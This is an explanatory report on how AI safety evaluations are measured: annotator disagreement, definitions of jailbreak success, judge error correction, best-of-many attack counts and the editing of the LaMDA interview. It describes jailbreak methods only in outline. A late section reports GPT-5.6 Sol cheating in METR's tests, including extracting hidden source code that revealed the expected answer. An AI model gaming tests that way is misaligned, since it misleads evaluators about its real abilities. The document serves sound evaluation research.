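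They suggest that a form could ask for a main concern and a secondary one, and ask about quality separately from harm. Writing comments slows annotators down, but an organiser could collect comments in a small pilot and use them to improve the questions.

### Rules that can be read in more than one way

The other two patterns that Oesterling and colleagues found in DICES concern replies that are neither harmful nor clear refusals. In one, the user says something offensive and the chatbot changes the subject. In the other, the chatbot responds with a friendly follow-up question, which may encourage the user to continue. The experts called these replies safe, but some raters called them unsafe.

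Oesterling and colleagues attribute this to an unclear rule and think the raters' view was reasonable. If the rule doesn't state whether the chatbot must object to an offensive remark, it can reasonably be read either way. But the method shows only that a rater tended to object when the chatbot changed the subject, not that the rule was the cause. The rater may have misread the instructions, interpreted them differently from the experts, or understood them and disagreed. The researchers acknowledge that their models show what annotators disagree on but not why, so they had to assign each pattern to a source themselves.

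Gaps in a question can divide annotators just as gaps in a rule can. In the HealthBench test, physicians decide whether a model's answer to a health question meets a written criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these verdicts, by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Nearly every case had exactly two graders, and graders disagreed on 22.5 per cent of cases. Since 77 per cent of the verdicts were "met", two graders marking at random at that rate would have disagreed about 35 per cent of the time, which implies a kappa of roughly 0.36.

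Physicians had separately tagged some of the questions for uncertainty, distinguishing those that lacked information or were unclearly worded from those to which medicine has no settled answer.

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing information or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

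Medical uncertainty made no difference to the rate of disagreement, perhaps because physicians can agree that an answer should admit the uncertainty. Missing information roughly doubled the rate. If a question doesn't give the patient's age, one physician may picture a healthy adult and another a frail one, so they grade the same advice differently. An organiser can fix this by adding the detail, but most of the disagreement would remain, because the tags explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in where physicians disagreed.

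Differences in strictness between physicians also explained little. They accounted for 2.4 per cent of the variation in verdicts, and leaving out the votes of seven unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion accounted for 15.8 per cent. Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the remaining 81.8 per cent as the unpredictable reactions of particular physicians to particular cases. This overstates those reactions, because their model had no term for the case itself, so the remainder also includes plain differences between good and bad answers, on which both graders agreed.

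Some of the disagreement may also arise because the same physician would grade a case differently on another day. No one in HealthBench graded a case twice, so the data can't show how much. Borgohain and Mariathas cite an earlier study of breast biopsies in which pathologists re-examining a borderline type of case repeated their own diagnosis only 53 per cent of the time.

### Language and place

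A single strict grader has little effect on the result among 186 graders, but can change it completely when there are only two. In *Anecdoctoring*, Cuevas, Dash and colleagues (2025) took false claims that fact-checkers in the United States and India had recorded and turned them into prompts asking for disinformation. They sent the prompts to four models from 2024, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5. A 3 meant a neutral answer, and a 4 or 5 meant a probable or actual violation, which counted as a successful attack. Four members of the team also scored 200 of the answers, with two people assigned to each country.

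Fleiss's kappa among the two people and GPT-4o was 0.962 for the American answers and 0.650 for the Indian ones. Cuevas and colleagues attribute the gap to one of the two people who scored the Indian answers, whose coding was "highly conservative". The other agreed with GPT-4o every time. When the team moved the cutoff from 4 to 3, kappa rose to 0.985, so nearly all of the disagreement was about where to draw the line between a neutral answer and a probable violation.

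Suppose GPT-4o and the first person count the same 80 of the 100 Indian answers as successes, and the second person accepts only 60 of those 80. Fleiss's kappa for all three is then 0.66, close to the published figure, but Cohen's kappa for the two people alone is 0.55. Including GPT-4o, which always agrees with the first person in this example, makes the two people seem to agree more than they do.

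Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues found in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) that annotators agreed no less in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin than in English. They wrote 400 harmful requests in English, translated them into the other two languages, and sent all three versions to six models. Two native speakers per language agreed on guidelines and worked examples, then answered yes-or-no questions about a sample of 2,160 answers. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.64 to 1.00.

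Every kappa of 1.00 was for refusals, which a keyword search had flagged before the annotators confirmed them. For whether an answer was harmful, kappa averaged 0.84 in English, 0.85 in Yoruba and 0.89 in Pidgin across the six models. Low values don't always indicate much disagreement. Qwen3 32B had a kappa of 0.66 for harm in Yoruba, where only about 1 per cent of its answers were harmful. Kappa would be 0.66 if both annotators marked the same one of its 120 answers as harmful and disagreed about only one other.

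The Yoruba answers may also have been easier to judge. Qwen3 understood only 8 per cent of the Yoruba requests. Llama 3.1 8B sometimes repeated the question, and Aya 101 repeated a greeting over and over, which annotators could agree was harmless even if they had different ideas of harm.

The two studies show that native speakers can agree as well in a language developers rarely test as in English, and that one person's use of a scale can look like a difference between countries. They can't show whether language or place affects agreement in general. The Indian sample mixed Hindi and English, so its kappa doesn't measure agreement in either language alone. Both teams discussed their rules beforehand, but one used a five-point scale for disinformation and the other used yes-or-no questions for several kinds of harm. Each country or language had only two annotators. Separating a person's habits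 from those of the place they come from would take a larger group of speakers from each place, all judging the same answers.

### Differing values

Oesterling and colleagues also compared groups of DICES raters by fitting a model to each group's majority verdict. In one conversation, a user claims the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot replies warmly about the wonders of nature and asks whether the user has seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, the chatbot suggests tea for a cough. Raters with a college education called this unsafe, while those with at most a high-school education called it safe.

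These differences may reflect values, but the evidence is thin. Oesterling and colleagues treat the objection to changing the subject as a sign of an unclear rule when individual raters raise it, but as a difference in values when a generation of raters shares it. They don't claim that age or education causes such differences. Homan and colleagues found that the raters' backgrounds added little to their model, which also suggests caution.

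One of Wang and colleagues' images is a clearer case. Its prompt contained a racial slur against Black people. All the Black annotators called the resulting image safe, and all the others called it unsafe. The groups were small, because each image had only a few dozen raters on average, but the result went against the common assumption that the people a slur targets will judge it most strictly.

Experts can also differ in their values. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 answers from four language models to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists used the same calibrated rubric of eight safety and quality factors. Their intraclass correlations, a measure of agreement, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below a common minimum of 0.40. On some measures, their average scores differed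 by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm and least about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

When interviewed, one psychiatrist put safety first, another prioritized keeping the person engaged, and a third stressed the person's culture. An answer that immediately gives a crisis line and ends the conversation might satisfy the first psychiatrist but trouble the second. Jafari and colleagues conclude that better measurement wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because each psychiatrist was applying a coherent philosophy.

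That conclusion is too strong for a study of three people. Only one person represented each approach, so the study can't separate a school of thought from one person's habits. The interviews also relied on the kind of self-explanation that Oesterling and colleagues distrust. A psychiatrist who gives low scores by temperament could sincerely offer a principle to justify them.

Other clinicians have agreed much more closely on the same subject. VERA-MH is a test of how chatbots respond to users who may be at risk of suicide. *VERA-MH* (2026), written by the test's developers, reports that clinicians who had trained with its rubric reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 on simulated conversations. The developers had reduced the number of questions and arranged the rest so that each answer determines the next question. The clinicians also read whole conversations, which gave them more context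 than the single replies that Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists saw.

This suggests that some of the psychiatrists' disagreement came from the rubric or from missing context. But narrower questions can also produce agreement because they leave out the difficult part. Two clinicians may agree that a chatbot asked about a suicide plan and still disagree about whether it should have asked at that moment. Raters can also agree on most questions and still have serious disagreements. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), which tested the same rubric, the most common disagreement between GPT-4o and a clinician was that GPT-4o rated as high potential for harm what the clinician rated as best practice.

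Clear criteria may matter more for agreement than expertise does. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), psychologists and psychiatrists helped write criteria for answering users with symptoms of psychosis, and non-specialist raters then applied them with substantial agreement. In *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*, nine physicians used a standard form to compare computer-written discharge notes but reached an alpha of only 0.326. Physicians deciding which of two notes is better can have different preferences about length, order and emphasis without any of them being wrong.

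### Keeping the disagreement or settling on one label

Researchers long treated disagreement mostly as noise and took a majority vote, which is still common. DICES instead includes every rater's verdict and demographic details, so that others can study who disagreed about what.

The best reason to keep separate verdicts is that a majority vote can hide a consistent objection. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups had rules that flagged conversations the majority had passed. An average can be just as misleading. If one psychiatrist scores an answer 1 and another scores it 5, the average of 3 suggests a mediocre answer, though neither psychiatrist thinks it is mediocre. Borgohain and Mariathas add that separate verdicts let a benchmark distinguish a model that is wrong from one that agrees with a minority of physicians.

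A single verdict is still sometimes needed, because a developer has to decide whether the chatbot should answer, and a test of an automated judge needs something to compare it with. The psychosis study compared its judge with its raters' consensus. Anyanwu and colleagues had a third person settle all 341 scores on which their annotators disagreed. Some disagreements also don't deserve preserving. If a rater mistakenly labelled the user's message instead of the chatbot's reply, keeping that verdict as a minority opinion would misrepresent both the rater and the chatbot. An organiser who attributes every disagreement to values may also never notice that the instructions are unclear.

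As a compromise, Oesterling and colleagues propose adding the rules of under-represented groups to those of the majority. Since each rule can only lower a text's safety rating, this would protect groups that object to something the majority accepts, but it would not help a group that accepts what others reject. For the image with the slur, the combined rules would match the judgment of everyone except the Black annotators.

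Organisers can at least keep the original verdicts, which nobody can recover from a single combined label. They still have to choose how to combine the verdicts. Suppose three annotators read 100 answers. All three call 5 answers harmful, exactly two call another 5 harmful, and only one calls a further 20 harmful. The rate of harmful answers is 5 per cent if the verdict must be unanimous, 10 per cent by majority vote, and 30 per cent if one annotator's verdict is enough.

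The choice should depend on how much harm a wrong label would do. For answers about suicide, one clinician's objection seems reason enough to read the answer again, even if two colleagues would have passed it. But if one objection also decided which answers a chatbot must withhold, the strictest annotator would have a veto, and users would lose many answers that most clinicians consider helpful.

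## How the definition of success changes the count

Combining several people's verdicts makes sense only if they all answered the same question. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, describe a model that agreed to explain how to make a bomb and then gave a recipe for a sauce. An annotator who asks whether the model refused would call this attack a success, because the model didn't refuse. An annotator who asks whether the model did what the tester wanted, or whether the answer could cause harm, would call it a failure. Those last two questions can also have different answers. If the model gave sincere instructions for a bomb that would never go off, it would more or less have done what the tester asked, but the instructions wouldn't help a bomber much.

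In another example from Wan and colleagues, a model asked for fake news writes a headline about a Tesla that runs on pizza and notes that the story is false. The model didn't refuse, and it wrote fake news of a sort, but hardly anyone would believe the story. Red teamers often publish a success rate without stating which of the three questions their judge answered.

### Where the definitions come from

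Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers, 66 of which reported an attack success rate. Only five developed their own definition of harm, 23 adopted one from earlier work, 18 left the definition to the model that judged the answers, and 23 gave none. Some papers did more than one of these. The rest mostly relied on harm ratings, safety classifiers or annotators.

Teams that use the same definition can compare their results more easily. But a borrowed definition may not fit the new study, and some barely define anything. One judge prompt from the reviewed papers is just an instruction to rate a text's "destructiveness or degree of harm" from 1 to 5. Another lists 14 kinds of harm, including animal abuse and financial crime.

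The counts cover papers that appeared at large conferences and use the term "red teaming" for their work. The counts may differ for company reports and for studies that use other terms, such as "jailbreaking".

### Eight evaluators and the same 1,040 answers

To find out how much the definition of success matters, Wan and colleagues had eight automatic evaluators judge the same answers. They took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, the collection that the reviewed papers reused most, and used two attacks on two older open models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. One attack added text to the request, and the other altered the model to suppress refusals. This produced 2,080 answers, and the first author labelled the 1,040 from the added-text attack by hand.

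The simplest evaluator searched each answer for 37 phrases such as "I cannot" and counted a success if it found none. Three others were classifiers, programs trained to sort text into categories. Llama Guard 3 labels text as safe or unsafe, the HarmBench classifier checks whether the text is a clear instance of what the request asked for, and OpenAI Moderation checks the answer for several kinds of harmful content without seeing the request. The last four evaluators each used GPT-4o with a different prompt from the reviewed papers, only two of which stated criteria for harm.

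| Evaluator | Success rate, Llama 2 | Success rate, Llama 3 | Kappa with human labels | Successes missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – | – |
| Phrase search | 6.7% | 6.3% | 0.69 | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 0.79 | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.65 | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 0.21 | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 0.65 | 16 | 16 |
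| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 0.76 | 10 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 0.71 | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 0.81 | 9 | 8 |

All eight evaluators gave the same verdict on 928 of the 1,040 answers, or 89 per cent. They agreed that 918 attacks had failed and 10 had succeeded. They disagreed on the other 112 answers, which included 39 of the 48 that the annotator had counted as successes and that a red teamer would want to know about.

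A judge can also match the annotator's success rate without counting the same answers as successes. GPT-4o with a scale and no criteria counted 48 successes, as many as the annotator, but the two agreed on only 32 of them. Its success rate also depended on the cutoff, falling from 4.6 per cent when scores of 3 or higher counted to 1.3 per cent when only a 5 counted, as some researchers require. The cutoff hardly affected the other scale judge's success rate because most of its scores were at the ends of its scale.

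Two evaluators ranked the models in opposite orders. Llama 2 was easier to attack according to the HarmBench classifier (4.4 per cent against 1.9), while Llama 3 was easier to attack according to OpenAI Moderation (7.7 per cent against 3.5). The human labels showed no clear difference. After the researchers corrected for making several comparisons, the OpenAI Moderation gap was statistically significant, but the HarmBench gap was not and could easily be chance.

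The two gaps have different causes. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successes against Llama 3, and 14 of those 16 were answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation wrongly counted 34 of Llama 3's responses as successes. Apparently 32 of these were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons, and it seems to have flagged them for mentioning bombs. Without those 32 refusals, the success rate it gives for attacks on Llama 3 would fall from 7.7 to 1.5 per cent.

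Chouldechova and colleagues cite a larger reversal from a jailbreaking study of two Claude models from 2024. A rule-based judge put the attack's success rate at 24 per cent for Claude Haiku and 40 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64 and 36 per cent.

The choice of evaluator matters less when the difference between attacks is large. All eight evaluators gave the attack that altered the model a higher success rate than the one that added text, by 58 to 91 percentage points, so a team that only wanted to know which attack was stronger could have used any of them.

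### What the human labels can settle

The kappa column shows how closely each evaluator agrees with one person's labels, which depend on that person's definition of success, so it isn't a ranking of the evaluators by accuracy. The annotator wrote the definition after a pilot and didn't change it afterwards. For severe requests, such as those about weapons or hacking, an attack succeeded if the model agreed and gave relevant steps, even if they wouldn't fully work. For less severe requests, such as those for fake news or insults, the answer had to be capable of causing harm, so obvious jokes didn't count.

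This is a sensible rule, but another team might require working instructions for a weapon, or count any fake news the model agreed to write. The kappas would then change even though the evaluators were the same, so Wan and colleagues call the labels a reference point rather than the truth. A second annotator would have shown how closely two people agree when applying the same rule, and whether 0.81 is about as high as an evaluator could be expected to score.

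Still, some of the disagreements are plainly mistakes. A refusal that mentions a bomb, for example, isn't a successful attack under any of the three questions. Other disagreements reflect a real choice about what counts as success. Llama 3 answered one request for fake news with a story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and GPT-4o with yes-or-no criteria passed it as parody.

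Stating the criteria in the prompt may help a little. For yes-or-no verdicts, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.81 with criteria and 0.76 without them, and for scales it was 0.71 with and 0.65 without, though the prompts differed in other ways too. But a judge model doesn't necessarily apply the definition in its prompt. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) reports tests of nine models on five collections of online text, each with its own definition of toxic, hateful or offensive. A better prompt corrected only 34.8 per cent of the labels that models got wrong at first.

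The models did react to the wording of a definition, labelling fewer texts as toxic when it was narrower, even if it was the wrong one for the collection. Their confidence scores were about as high with a wrong definition as with the right one, so an organiser who had pasted in the wrong definition could not have noticed the mistake from the scores. Casanova and colleagues studied toxic language, and models may do better or worse at judging answers to harmful requests.

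### Convincing answers that don't work

Even a judge that checks for harm may count an answer as a successful attack when it only sounds dangerous. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* with 154 deliberately false answers that models had given instead of refusing. Five existing automatic judging methods counted between 57 and 96 per cent of these answers as successful attacks.

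The researchers' own method breaks an answer into steps, checks each step against a web search, checks that the steps are in a workable order, and scores whether someone could follow them. It still counted 42 per cent of the false answers as successes, though some of those verdicts may be correct because nobody checked that every answer was wrong.

The researchers also applied their method to samples of answers that four public benchmarks had recorded as successes. For three of the benchmarks, it rejected between 22.1 and 51.0 per cent of the sampled answers.

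Many harmful requests are for procedures, so the order of the steps matters. Wu and colleagues took 137 ordinary how-to guides and rearranged the steps so that at least one came too early to work. With StrongREJECT, an established evaluator, the verdict changed for only 1.5 per cent of the guides it had accepted in their original order. With the new method, it changed for 61 per cent. Wu and colleagues used a language model to identify which steps depended on others, so a few of the rearranged guides may still work.

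A stricter definition suits some purposes better than others, and Wu and colleagues offer theirs as an addition to checks for refusal. A developer that wants its model to refuse all requests for bomb instructions has a problem if the model gives them, even if they are wrong, especially as its next model may get them right. A public institute that wants to know how much the model would help a bomber has to find out whether the instructions work.

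In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) score each answer separately for "legitimization" and "enablement" before reaching a verdict. Judging by the names, the first measures whether an answer makes harmful conduct seem acceptable, and the second whether it helps someone carry it out. An answer that praises burglary without explaining how to commit it would presumably score high on legitimization and low on enablement.

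### The true rate and the reported rate

Chouldechova and colleagues, who showed that many of the 160 "harmful" prompts were not clearly harmful, use measurement theory from the social sciences to explain what a success rate estimates. They distinguish three things:

- The true criterion, $s$, is what the organiser means by success. For each request and answer it gives 1 (success) or 0 (failure), as an expert who applied the rule perfectly would.
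- The judge, $J$, applies that criterion in practice, sometimes wrongly.
- The quantity to be estimated, $\alpha$, is the probability that an attack succeeds by the true criterion, given the kinds of request and the conditions of the attack.

The published success rate can differ from $\alpha$ because the test was small, the requests were not of the intended kind, or $J$ makes mistakes. The true criterion may also be a bad one. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of counting any answer that contains the word "hibiscus" as a success. A judge could apply this rule perfectly, but the result would have nothing to do with safety.

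Comparing two success rates makes sense only if they estimate comparable quantities, a requirement Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence. A medical study that compared three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one would not meet this requirement, no matter how many patients took part. Each success rate must also be a good measurement of the quantity it estimates, $\alpha$, which they call measurement validity.

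A short calculation shows how a judge's mistakes change the reported rate. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. In a test of $N$ attacks, about $\alpha N$ succeed, and the judge counts $\text{TPR} \cdot \alpha N$ of them. The other $(1-\alpha)N$ fail, and the judge counts $\text{FPR} \cdot (1-\alpha)N$ of those. Adding the two numbers and dividing by $N$ gives

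$$\text{expected rate} = \text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - \alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this formula to two equally vulnerable systems, with half of the attacks on each succeeding. The judge classifies 80 per cent of the answers from each system correctly, but its verdicts give success rates of 46 per cent for one and 60 per cent for the other. The table shows error rates that produce this result for 100 attacks on each system.

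| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 50 | 50 |
| True positive rate | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| False positive rate | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Real successes that the judge counts | 38 | 45 |
| Failed attacks that the judge counts | 8 | 15 |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |
| Correct verdicts | 80 | 80 |

The judge labels system B's answers "success" more readily, perhaps because they are longer or more dramatic. It makes the same number of mistakes on both systems, but its mistakes on A are mostly missed successes and those on B are mostly false alarms. A team that checked only the judge's accuracy would find nothing wrong and conclude that B was less safe.

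OpenAI Moderation's errors were uneven in this way in Wan and colleagues' test. Measured against the human labels, its false positive rate was 2.2 per cent for Llama 2 (11 of 498 failed attacks) and 6.9 per cent for Llama 3 (34 of 494).

False positives matter most when few attacks succeed. Suppose a judge has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05. If the real attack success rates against two models are 1 and 3 per cent, the judge will on average report 5.85 and 7.55 per cent. One model is three times as vulnerable as the other, but the reported rates would make them look similar.

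Comparing a model with itself removes part of the error. Maple and colleagues sent harmful requests to eight open models, first as written and then disguised by known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08 to 18.65 per cent. If the judge's error rates are the same in both conditions, the formula gives

$$\text{reported rise} = (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}) \times \text{real rise}$$

The false alarms cancel out, and the reported rise is somewhat too small. With a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1, a real rise of 10 points would appear as a rise of 8.

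That is reassuring only if the jailbreaks don't affect the judge. A disguised request often produces an odd answer, which may be harder to judge than a plain refusal. Maple and colleagues found that their judge models tended to label safe answers as unsafe. Three of the larger systems seemed safer under attack than when not attacked. The researchers list the judge's behaviour as one possible cause. Another is that the systems refuse requests because they look like jailbreaks, regardless of their content.

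### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

An organiser who knows both error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{reported rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 for system A and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 for system B, both of which equal the true rate of 0.50.

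To find the judge's error rates, people have to label a sample of answers, and they should do this for each system. If the organiser measured the judge only on system A and used the same error rates for B, the corrected rate for B would be (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60, or 73 per cent. The false gap between the systems would grow from 14 points to 23, making the comparison less accurate than it was without the correction.

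Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data, though with exam questions instead of attacks. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on a set of biology questions, but one judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting those verdicts with the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 19 to 49 points behind, so it excluded Gemma's actual lead.

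Fiedler recommends checking whether TPR − FPR differs between the models, and treats a difference as a warning sign. He adds that a small difference doesn't prove that sharing is safe. For example, the value is 0.60 for both system A and system B, so evaluators have to compare the two error rates separately to see the problem.

The correction is also sensitive to small estimation errors when successes are rare. If the judge has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05, a model with a true success rate of 2 per cent would have a reported rate of 6.7 per cent. If the organiser estimated the false positive rate as 0.06, the corrected rate would be 0.8 per cent, and if the estimate were 0.04, it would be 3.1 per cent. A small labelled sample could easily put the estimate off by one percentage point in either direction.

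*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automatic judges' verdicts with human labels on attacks against four open models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges were often hardly better than chance, and their accuracy varied with the model and the attack.

The comparison was harder than an ordinary test because people labelled only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out most plain refusals, which are easy to judge. The same four judges would presumably be right much more often on a full set of answers. The human labels also counted an answer as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work, so a judge with a stricter definition that required working instructions would have been marked wrong on those answers.

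A judge can raise many false alarms. By the paper's counts, people confirmed as harmful only 1,437 of the 6,642 answers the judge flagged, or 22 per cent. The paper gives that share as 78 per cent, apparently because the researchers swapped two percentages.

### One try or 392

Even with a perfect judge, the success rate depends on how many tries count as one attack. If a single try succeeds with probability $p$ and the tries are independent, the chance that all $K$ tries fail is $(1-p)^K$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

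$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

With $p$ = 0.01 and $K$ = 392, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98 per cent. The same model will almost always succeed at a request if one success in 392 attempts is enough, even though each attempt almost always fails.

Chouldechova and colleagues examined a comparison in which Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89 per cent for their own attack and 31 per cent for an established one. For each request, Huang's team drew eight answers under each of 49 sampling settings, 392 in total, and kept the one that a scoring program rated highest. The established attack got one answer per request. Huang's attack may still be better, but these figures can't show that because the two attacks had such different numbers of attempts.

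Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models with 100 requests. The success rate for a single try stayed near 20 per cent under most settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose as the settings made the answers more varied. With more varied answers, some requests became less likely to succeed on a given try, while others that had almost never succeeded gained a small chance of success.

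This means one can't put the average success rate into the formula. Suppose two models each average 20 per cent over ten requests. The first always answers two of the requests and never the other eight, so its rate is 20 per cent however often the tester tries. The second answers each request one time in five, so its expected rate after ten tries is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent.

Repeating a prompt unchanged can succeed about as often as using an elaborate attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the 160 prompts to Llama 2 7B 50 times and got at least one "success" for 83 per cent of them. Chu's team, who wrote the prompts, had reported 31 per cent for a single try and 88 per cent for the best of 17 jailbreaks. The two teams didn't use identical judges, and a model that answers a harmless prompt hasn't failed, so the 83 per cent figure is weak evidence about the model's safety. But the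 result suggests that a new attack should have to beat repetition with the same number of tries.

Counting any success in many tries is reasonable if the likely attacker is persistent. A person who wants dangerous instructions can ask 392 times, but they also have to recognise the one good answer among 391 bad ones, which a novice may be unable to do. The single-try rate is more relevant for an ordinary user who asks once.

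Testers can also vary an attack's wording between tries. Suppose a tester has three wordings, and each works on three of ten goals, with no overlap. The success rate is 90 per cent if a goal counts as achieved when any of the wordings works, and 30 per cent if the tester must use the same wording for all ten. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers had used the name "Top-1" for both kinds of rate.

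Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to be wrong. If a judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless answers, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 392 tries is again 98 per cent. A model that never gave a harmful answer would then appear to fail on nearly every request. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports a less extreme case, an attack that sends up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request. This attack had the highest success rate in one comparison, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged answers that people had confirmed as harmful.

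### Cheating in METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

Evaluators who measure ability must also decide what counts as a success. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes in 50% of attempts. The model worked through software tasks as an agent, without a human tester questioning it.

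In some runs the model cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these runs.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
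| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is far beyond the range in which METR's tasks give reliable results. Excluding the cheating left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why that interval is so wide. Other test scores from OpenAI and the general trend led METR to believe that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

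Counting a cheated run as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do, but counting it as a failure may underrate the model, which might have solved the task honestly without the shortcut. The Ines case raised a smaller version of this problem, when a staff member's hint helped her get the answer. In both cases the record shows that the attempt had help, but not how it would have ended without it.

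## What published accounts leave out or add

METR published all three of its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol and explained why they differed. The public sees most tests only as a one-paragraph summary or a few striking lines of dialogue, which people who never saw the conversation then retell. Fuller records exist for two famous cases, an interview with Google's chatbot LaMDA and a test in which GPT-4 hired someone to get past a CAPTCHA, the kind of puzzle websites use to keep programs out. Comparing those records with the versions that circulated shows what each account left out and, in one case, what a later writer added.

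### Nine conversations presented as one

Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI group, began talking to LaMDA in autumn 2021 to test whether it used discriminatory or hateful language. According to The Washington Post's *The Google engineer who thinks the company’s AI has come to life*, he noticed the chatbot producing text about its rights and personhood, and followed up. In April 2022 he sent Google executives a document on the subject. In June, after Google had put him on leave, he published an interview with LaMDA as evidence that it was sentient, meaning roughly that it had feelings and experiences.

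The published claim had little to do with the original assignment. Lemoine told the Post that he had concluded as a priest, not as a scientist, that LaMDA was a person, and had then tried to prove it by experiment. He also told LaMDA that he wanted to convince more engineers that it was a person.

Lemoine's public version of the interview, *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (2022), opens with a short note about the editing. The document that went to Google, which Lemoine wrote with a collaborator under the same title, has a longer note near the end.

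| Change | Internal document | Opening note of the public version |
|---|---|---|
| Joined separate sessions | Yes, nine over two days | Yes, "several" |
| Reworded the human prompts | Yes, and marked them | Yes, and marked them |
| Changed the order of exchanges | Sometimes | Not mentioned |
| Cut material for length | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Joined several replies into one | Sometimes, after prompts such as "continue" | Not mentioned |

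The public note states that the editors never changed LaMDA's responses, which is true of the words, since the internal document also calls every response verbatim. But LaMDA looks more fluent when a reply it gave in three pieces, with a person asking for more each time, appears as a single speech.

According to the internal document, Lemoine held four conversations on 28 March 2022, and his collaborator held five on 30 March. By these dates, no three-way chat took place, although the interview reads like one and an early prompt mentions "the three of us". The questioner changes eight times in the text, and each change is a jump of two days, forwards or backwards.

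In one passage the collaborator asks what it is like to take in everything at once, and LaMDA replies that being sentient makes life an adventure. Lemoine then seems to follow up by asking whether LaMDA ever loses awareness of the world around it. He had typed that question two days before this exchange, and nothing marks the question as edited.

In the interview, 18 of roughly 115 human prompts are marked "[edited]", but the published text omits their original wording. Lemoine explains that the edits usually came where text from different conversations was joined, so the marks roughly show where the joins are. One edited prompt falls between two replies about loneliness. LaMDA's first reply is that it gets lonely after days without talking to anyone, and its second is that it has never experienced loneliness as people do, because it doesn't go through such separations. Without the original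 logs, readers can't tell whether the program contradicted itself from one message to the next or the editors placed replies from two sessions side by side.

Joining separate conversations into one interview is a problem even on Lemoine's own theory. He and his collaborator believed that LaMDA generated "personas" whose properties could differ between conversations, and they left open whether each might be separately sentient. They called this potentially one of the most important things they had learned, and acknowledged that an edited interview leaves it out. If they were right, the single speaker in the interview could combine up to nine personas. They also didn't know which underlying model they had been talking to, because the interface hid it, though they named a colleague who could find out.

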